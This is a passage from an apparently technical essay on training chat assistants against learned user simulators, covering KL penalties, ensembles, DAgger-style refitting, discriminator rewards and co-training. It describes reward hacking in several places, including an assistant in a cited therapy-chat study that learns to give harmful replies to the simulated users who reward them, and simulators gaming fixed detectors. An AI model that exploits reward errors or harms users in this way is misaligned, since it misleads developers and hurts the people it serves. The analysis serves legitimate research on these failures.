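Without a penalty, pressing for confirmation scores highest. With $\lambda = 1$, asking the questions scores highest, and with $\lambda = 2$, the assistant goes back to writing immediately, as the old assistants did. If tenants prefer the questions, 1 is the right setting, but we can't use the simulators to find that out. In the earlier example with 100 strategies, a penalty that ruled out the ten unfamiliar ones would raise the average real improvement from 0.75 to 2.2. It would also rule out any of the ten that happened to be excellent.

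Disagreement between simulators is harder to measure in text than in a robot's position, because people's replies vary. If two simulators both give "just write it" a 60% probability and a proper answer 40%, their predictions are identical, but messages sampled from each will differ 48% of the time. If the second simulator reverses the probabilities, the two make different predictions about what most people do, but their messages differ only slightly more often, 52% of the time.

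A developer can measure disagreement better by comparing the probabilities that each simulator gives to the same message. This requires one pass through each model, which takes less compute than generating new text. But some of the measured disagreement will come from differences in wording, such as "pls" versus "please", so the developer has to group equivalent messages first, as with the one-step error.

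Shared errors are a more serious problem. Simulators fine-tuned from the same base model on the same logs differ mainly in random details of training. If the base model tends to answer questions neatly, every copy may produce a tidy paragraph about the boiler after the third question. The spread would then be close to zero, and the penalty would vanish where it was needed. Even for robots, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) write in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* that ensembles estimate uncertainty less precisely than Gaussian processes, the kind of model PILCO uses.

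An error shared by several learned models can prevent a training method from learning. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) deliberately corrupted the predictions of five learned models of a simulated running robot. In every iteration, they added noise and a bias to each model's predicted state, drawing each model's bias at random between 0 and a maximum. ME-TRPO failed to learn when the maximum was 0.5 or 1.0.

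The biases differed between models, but none was negative, so all five models erred in the same direction. The average bias was 0.5, with a maximum of 1.0, and the standard deviation between models was only 0.29. The models' disagreement therefore understated their error, and averaging over the models couldn't remove that error.

Clavera and colleagues' own method still learned to run forward with these biased models. It trains a policy that a single update can adapt to any model in the ensemble, instead of one that has to suit all of them. They measured the policy's performance before adapting it, so the training itself must have made it more robust. For an assistant, this method would multiply the number of conversations needed, since every update requires conversations with each simulator before and after a trial adjustment. The experiment also used artificial errors, so it doesn't show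 how often ordinary training produces errors that all the models share.

Simulators of different kinds share fewer errors. In Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator tests, training against plain role-play seemed to add 20 points. A developer who trusted only the lowest gain across the simulators would have discounted 8 of them. The other 12 were also misleading, since people saw no improvement, though the judges may account for some of those points.

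### Keeping the assistant close to the logs

A developer can also limit $\varepsilon_\pi$ itself by penalising the assistant for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the score of the conversation, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If there is only one reply to choose, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{R/c}$ and rescales. Take a trick that the original assistant would use once in 10,000 conversations and that scores 3 points more than an ordinary reply. With $c = 1$, its frequency rises to about 0.2%. With $c = 0.3$, it rises to 69%. A good reply with the same starting frequency and score gets the same treatment.

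The penalty works well against the kind of shift in the earlier example, where the old assistant asked a question in 20% of its turns and the new one in 80%. That change amounts to 0.83 nats per turn, or 4.2 over five turns. If the developer allows 1 nat over the five turns, spread evenly, the new assistant can ask questions in about 48% of its turns. Five questions in a row then occur in 2.5% of five-turn conversations instead of 33%. The simulator's fault after the fifth question would matter much less, but the assistant couldn't reach 80% even if that were the right rate.

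A limit on the average is weaker against rare behavior. In Williams and colleagues' therapy-chat task, the assistant learned to behave badly only with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If it started with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving those users a harmful reply and ended up giving one to each of them, the change would use only $0.02 \times \log 10{,}000 = 0.18$ nats per conversation of the same 1-nat limit. The penalty also counts harmless changes of wording, so an assistant that has switched to shorter sentences has less of the limit left for useful changes.

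The choice of $\pi_0$ matters too. Developers normally use the assistant as it was before reinforcement learning, but the assistant that collected the simulator's data may be quite different. Suh and colleagues started from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in their logs, so staying close to Qwen wouldn't necessarily keep the conversations close to the logs. A penalty relative to GPT-4 would require GPT-4's probabilities, which outsiders generally can't get in full. The developer could first fine-tune the new assistant on the logged replies and use the result as $\pi_0$, but reinforcement learning would then start from an imitation of an older model.

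Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in their reward-model experiments had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score for the same distance from the initial policy. They caution that this result could depend on their settings.

### Mixing and filtering simulated conversations

Baolin Peng and colleagues applied Dyna to conversation in 2018 with Deep Dyna-Q. Their system for booking movie tickets learned from a limited number of conversations with users and from additional conversations with a model fitted to those users' responses. It did badly when the simulated conversations were poor. Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q, a variant that Shang-Yu Su and colleagues introduced the same year, added a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real experience from simulated. The system learned from simulated experience only if the discriminator accepted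 it as real.

These systems chose from a short list of dialogue actions, and filtering is much harder with free text. Meshi and colleagues' classifier told simulated shoppers from real ones almost perfectly, so as a filter it would have rejected almost all the simulated ones. Because much of the difference was in vocabulary, a filter could easily select for wording instead of realistic decisions. It would also be trained on logs of real conversations with the old assistant, so it might reject a realistic response to a new kind of question because the question is unfamiliar.

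Filtering can also change the mix of users. Suppose half of the simulated tenants refuse to answer questions, as half of real tenants do. The simulator writes refusals clumsily, so the filter rejects half of them while accepting all the cooperative tenants. Refusals then fall from a half to a third of the remaining conversations. These conversations look more realistic, but the assistant now gets too much reward for asking questions.

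Mixing in real conversations dilutes the simulator's errors without removing them. If a trick gains 2 points with simulated users and loses 0.5 with real people, the assistant will still learn it unless at least 80% of the training conversations are with real people. Old logs can't make up that share if the old assistant never tried the trick, because they contain no user reactions to it and the 0.5-point loss never enters the training data.

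## Can the simulator be kept realistic as the assistant changes?

A developer can correct the simulator during training, most directly by having people talk to the new assistant and then refitting the simulator with their conversations included. Short rollouts, penalties and filters leave the simulator's errors in place.

### New conversations in every round

The standard algorithm of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It trains a policy to imitate an expert, such as a person steering a car. The first policy learns from recordings of the expert. That policy then steers the car, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches. DAgger adds these situations and actions to the recordings, trains the next policy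 on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can do part of the steering, so a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

Let $\ell(s,\hat\pi)$ be the policy's imitation loss in state $s$, and $d_{\hat\pi}$ the distribution of states that the policy itself produces. If the number of rounds $N$ is of the order of the task's length $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies satisfies

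$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\right] \le \varepsilon_N + O(1/T).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy of that type on the data from all the rounds. Fitting to recordings alone gives no such guarantee for the states the policy itself reaches. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the result holds for any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

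Ross and Bagnell adapted the loop to learned dynamics in 2012. For an assistant and a user simulator, it would go like this:

1. Fit the simulator to all the human conversations collected so far.
2. Train the assistant against it.
3. Have people talk to the new assistant, and add those conversations to the data along with more from the original source.
4. Return to step 1.

Their bound for fitting the simulator once contained two coverage ratios, and the one for the newly trained policy could be infinite. Collecting data repeatedly removes that ratio but not the other, so the original data still have to include the kind of behavior a good assistant would show.

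A few conversations with the new assistant can add many examples of situations that are rare in the old logs. In the earlier example, the old assistants asked a question in 20% of their turns and the new one does so in 80%. About 3 of 10,000 logged five-turn conversations have a question in every turn, compared with about 33 of 100 new ones.

The obstacle is that the expert a user simulator learns from is a person. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) applies DAgger to text generators, but its expert is another model, which can continue any unfinished text the student produces, as often as needed. For a user simulator, each round needs new people who want something from the assistant. Suh and colleagues propose refreshing their simulator with new human conversations. If they did so every 50 steps of a 300-step run, with as many people as in their human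 study, six rounds would produce about 1,700 conversations, under 1% of the simulator's original training set. Fifty steps take about half a day, so waiting for participants would probably take longer than the training itself.

A company with a popular chatbot constantly receives new conversations, but these are with the released assistant. To see how users react to the assistant in training, the company would have to show customers a partly trained model, which it may not want to do.

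The new conversations still leave out some unfamiliar histories. Every user message in them comes from a person, so the simulator still isn't trained to continue after its own odd messages. A developer could show people a half-simulated conversation and ask what they would write next. They would have to guess what an invented user would say, but their guesses may still be better than having no human examples.

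### Giving the closest data more weight

In the example, only about 36 of the 10,100 conversations in the combined data would have five questions, so they would have very little influence on an ordinary fit. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in MBPO, the short-rollout method for robots, which fits its model to the data from all past policies equally. On two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the model was less accurate on the current policy's data than on all the data together. Training the model for longer made no obvious difference.

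Their method, PDML (policy-adapted dynamics model learning), gives each past policy $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_n 1/\xi_n},$$

where $\xi_i$ is the average distance between its action probabilities and the current policy's. Three old policies at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would get 59%, 29% and 12%. The current policy then gets a weight at least as large as any of these, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

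After every 1,000 steps in the environment, the team tested the models on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy. On three robots, PDML's one-step error was much smaller than MBPO's. Its compounding error over several steps was also smaller on Hopper, the only robot for which they plot it. Returns rose by 16% on Hopper, 21% on a two-legged walker and 42% on a humanoid. Weighting the data by age instead, with the best of four decay rates for each robot, raised returns by 8%, 6% and 25%. So weighting old data by how similar its policy was to the current one helped more than weighting it by age alone.

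PDML needs data from policies near the current one, and a fixed set of chat logs may have none. If the two assistants in the logs are at distances of 0.90 and 0.95 from the new one, PDML gives them weights of 51% and 49%, so the reweighting changes almost nothing. Weighting each conversation by how likely the new assistant would be to produce it is more selective. But only 3 of the 10,000 logged conversations have five questions, and those 3 would carry a third of the total weight, so the simulator would learn from just three users how people react to a fifth question.

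Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues also warn that a model adapted this way may generalise less well and do poorly on tasks that require exploration. That matters for an assistant in training, since each update may lead it to behave in slightly new ways.

### Practising on its own rollouts

Another family of methods uses only existing recordings to train a model to recover from its own mistakes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes one from 2015, Data as Demonstrator by Arun Venkatraman and colleagues, which treats prediction over many steps as an imitation problem. The model starts from a recorded state and predicts several steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next. Each predicted state then becomes a new training input, with the recorded state from the following step as the correct answer. Erik Talvitie proposed a similar method, hallucinated replay,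 in 2014.

This makes sense for a thrown ball. If the model predicts a position two centimetres too high, the ball's next recorded position is still nearly the right answer, and training the model to predict that position pulls it back towards the real path.

A recorded conversation may not contain a correct next message for the simulator to learn from. Suppose the real tenant told the assistant how long the boiler had been out, the assistant asked whether he had complained, and he wrote "yes, twice". In the rollout, the simulated tenant writes "just write it" instead of saying how long the boiler has been out, and the assistant writes the letter. Pairing this new history with the recorded next message would teach the simulator to respond to a finished letter with "yes, twice". The method works when a small error leaves the correct continuation almost unchanged, but in a conversation one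 different message can make the rest of the recording irrelevant.

*TRACER* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole conversations. Its simulator first learns from human dialogues, then talks to a fixed assistant until the simulated customer agrees, drops out or reaches the turn limit. Each message comes with a score for the customer's intent. Dynamic time warping, an algorithm that aligns two sequences that move at different speeds, matches the simulated conversation to a real one that began the same way. How closely the two match determines the reward for the conversation, and differences at particular turns adjust the credit for each message.

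A simulated customer can therefore reach the same decision one turn later with little penalty. But it is still rewarded for matching the human conversation, whatever the assistant does, which is the same fault found in labels written with hindsight. If the real customer gave up on the fourth turn because of a useless answer, a simulated customer who gets a good answer from a better assistant would still get a higher reward for giving up at about the same point.

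### A detector that keeps learning

A developer can reward the simulator for any reply that passes for human, instead of asking for one particular reply. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, trained a simulator this way in repeated competition with a discriminator. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, applied the idea to general chat and produced UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM-8b.

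They started with an eight-billion-parameter simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five user turns with Qwen3.5-9B. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

The quality score is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts talking like an assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator communicates, and termination rewards the simulator for stopping once it has communicated all of them. The naturalness reward is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real. Every 25 steps, the team retrained the discriminator on a mix of new and older simulated conversations.

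With a fixed discriminator, the simulator earned the full naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations. The table compares the alternatives. The first column of figures is the share of conversations that at least one of three detectors rated as probably human. The second is the average score, out of 100, from a detector trained to recognise that simulator.

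| Training | Passed at least one detector | Score from its own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 25.3 |
| RL without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 |
| RL, fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| RL, language model rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 |
| RL, language model compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0 |
| RL, discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 9.4 |
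| Real people | 100% | 96.4 |

Using the fixed discriminator or either language-model judge to reward naturalness made the simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward. The simulator was itself exploiting errors in its reward, even though the assistant was not yet being trained.

Retraining the discriminator prevented the worst loss of realism. UserLM-2.0 produced natural, complete and properly ended conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. But two of its three naturalness scores fell during reinforcement learning, so the figures don't support the claim that this came without any loss of naturalness. The score from its own detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and the score from a detector trained on all the simulators fell from 50.7 to 36.1. The score from a commercial detector of AI text rose from 50.7 to 59.2. The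 pass rate rose because a conversation has to fool only one of the three detectors to pass.

Gul and colleagues did not train an assistant against UserLM-2.0. They used only one assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, to train and test the simulator, and they name using a wider range of assistants as a next step.

### Human-sounding in reply to what?

The UserLM-2.0 discriminator receives the user's messages and goal but none of the assistant's replies. Gul and colleagues left the replies out because the real conversations were with ChatGPT and the simulated ones with Qwen, so the discriminator could have identified every simulated conversation from the assistant's style. Omitting them causes problems when a new assistant prompts people to behave differently.

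Suppose a new assistant always begins with a question, and 80% of real users would answer it. In the logs, where assistants seldom asked anything, only 5% of users' second messages are answers. Now take a perfect simulator, which answers the new assistant 80% of the time. The best possible discriminator, trained on equal numbers of logged and simulated messages, would give an answer a probability of being real of

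$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.80} = 6\%,$$

and any other message $0.95/(0.95+0.20) = 83\%$. With a threshold of 50%, only the simulated users who don't answer earn the reward. Training would make a perfect simulator worse, pulling it back towards how people treated the old assistant.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and Qwen may not behave differently enough from ChatGPT for it to matter much in UserLM-2.0. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help, because its new data are all simulated and the real conversations stay the same. The comparison between real and simulated conversations becomes fair only if the real ones also include people talking to the new assistant.

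Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, avoid the mismatch by comparing two replies to the same recorded history. A large language model receives the user's past conversations, the current one, a real reply and a simulated reply. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is more likely to be the person's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

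The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

In one test, 360 people each saw a user's past messages and picked which of two replies that user had written. On chat conversations, they picked the reply from the simulator trained with the new reward 57% of the time (95% interval 52% to 62%), compared with 49% for a simulator trained only by fine-tuning. If simulated replies had the same distribution as real ones, people would pick them half the time. The fine-tuned simulator is closer to that, though the paper counts the 57% as an improvement. The higher figure suggests that the simulated replies matched people's idea of the user slightly better than the user's own replies did. The gain was clearer on Reddit discussions, from 41% with fine-tuning alone to 50% with the new reward.

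The simulated and real replies both follow a history that really occurred, so the reward is informative about people. The reward can't be computed for a history that only the new assistant would produce, because there is no real reply for comparison. Without a real reply, the judge could assess only whether the simulated one sounds human. "Just write it" and a patient answer to the third question both sound human, but the assistant's training depends on how many people would write each. The team did not train an assistant with the simulator.

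### Rewarding difficult behavior and inner reactions

Phan and colleagues addressed the problem that simulated users are too easy. They trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on ordinary conversations and on a dataset in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these notes they derived 13 kinds of behavior, including unstated criteria, shifting requirements and refusal to clarify. During reinforcement learning, the simulator plays a customer who has to show one of these behaviors while talking to a fixed support agent. The reward combines scores for whether the behavior appears, whether it comes at a suitable moment, how natural it is and whether it fits the facts of the case.

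The team then froze MIMESIS, trained agents against it and tested them in eight environments, three of them new to the agents. With nine simulators not used in training, these agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained against GPT-5.5. They scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The study didn't test the agents with people.

That is good evidence that harder simulated users make agents more adaptable, but weaker evidence that the simulated users are realistic, because the training task specifies their behavior in advance. A judge can confirm that a refusal to clarify is well timed and believable without knowing whether 5% or 50% of people would refuse this particular agent.

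Phan and colleagues raised the average further, to 31.1, by giving the agent feedback based on the simulator's private thoughts. A coaching model turns each thought and the following message into advice, which determines how strongly training reinforces each word of the agent's reply. If the simulator reacts wrongly to an unfamiliar reply, the error would therefore affect the agent through the coaching as well as the conversation.

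Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used the simulator as the only source of reward. Before writing each message, their simulator writes a short evaluation of the assistant's reply and rates it from 1 to 5. It learned to do this from evaluations that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after reading WildChat conversations, so the training evaluations are a model's guesses at what users thought. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

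An assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of the checklist requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8% before training. Training with an external judge gave about the same result (41.1%) but took more than twice the computation. A language model checked whether the requirements were met, and no people tried the assistants.

Using one model for both the simulated user's reactions and the ratings removes the need for an external judge, but a single error can then make both too favorable. A WildBench score doesn't measure this risk. With an external judge, an assistant that elicits an unrealistic message from the simulated user still needs a good rating from a second model. Without one, if the simulator is wrong about how people feel when asked a third question, the assistant is trained directly on the wrong rating.

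### More varied users

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the trouble to lack of variety. Language models tend to repeat their most typical response, which researchers call mode collapse. An assistant trained against such a simulator learns a narrow strategy that works on that response and does badly with users who respond differently. An earlier paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, attributes mode collapse to training on the preferences of people, who tend to favor familiar text. If so, a learned simulator fine-tuned from a base model should suffer less from it. But reinforcement learning can also reduce variety, as shown by the narrow habits UserLM-2.0 developed under a fixed discriminator.

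Yu and colleagues' first remedy, verbalized sampling, comes from the earlier paper. The simulator writes several possible user messages with a probability for each, and the program draws one. The second remedy, co-training, trains the assistant together with a population of simulators that also keep learning. On three benchmarks covering persuasion, customer service and cooperation, verbalized sampling improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and co-training improved it by up to 14%. Yu and colleagues also report a similar gain with real users. The assistants trained with MIMESIS and with the self-rating simulator haven't been tested with real users.

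Variety in simulated users helps only to the extent that each kind of response occurs about as often as it does among real users. Suppose the boiler assistant scores 6 for writing the letter at once. If it asks a question first, it scores 8 when the tenant answers, 5 when the tenant replies "just write it", and 0 when the tenant leaves. Whether asking scores higher on average depends on how often tenants respond in each of these ways.

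| Simulated or real tenants | Answer | "Just write it" | Leave | Average score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed simulator | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Simulator with stated probabilities | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.6 |
| Real tenants | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.5 |

The varied simulator is much more accurate, but the assistant still learns to ask questions when it shouldn't. The probabilities a model outputs are its own estimates, and like the rest of the simulator, they are least supported by data when the assistant does something new.

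### When both sides learn

Co-training updates the simulators as the assistant changes. But without new human data, nothing ensures that the simulators adapt to the assistant as people would.

Suppose the simulators earn part of their reward when the task succeeds. The assistant starts to offer options labeled A, B and C, and simulated tenants who reply with only a label get their letter about the boiler sooner. These replies become more common, so the assistant relies on them more, and soon it can hardly handle a tenant who ignores the options and complains about the landlord. Both sides' rewards rise throughout. Using a population of simulators doesn't necessarily prevent this, since they all learn from the same assistant.

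Suh and colleagues note that populations of game-playing agents can settle on conventions that don't work with people, as agents trained only with one another could in Overcooked. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the two usual kinds of simulated partners, those copied from human recordings and those evolved in a population, tend to miss much of the variety in how real people play, and that agents trained with them often coordinate poorly with humans.

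A developer can keep the simulators realistic on logged histories by continuing to fit them to human logs while they co-train with the assistant. But the logs don't directly constrain the simulators on histories that only the new assistant produces, so the simulators and the assistant could drift together there.

Yu and colleagues report gains with unfamiliar simulators and real users, which suggests that their co-training hadn't drifted far by the time they stopped. Tests with unfamiliar simulators alone would be less certain evidence. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter agent on retail tasks with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer, then tested each agent with both. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and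 8.8 points. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger model scored higher when the smaller model was the customer, and the two agents tied when the larger model was the customer.

Each agent had only one training run, and those leads amount to about four and nine conversations out of 102, so chance may explain the reversal. But a developer who tested once, with one unfamiliar simulator, could have judged either customer better for training, depending on the test simulator and when training stopped.
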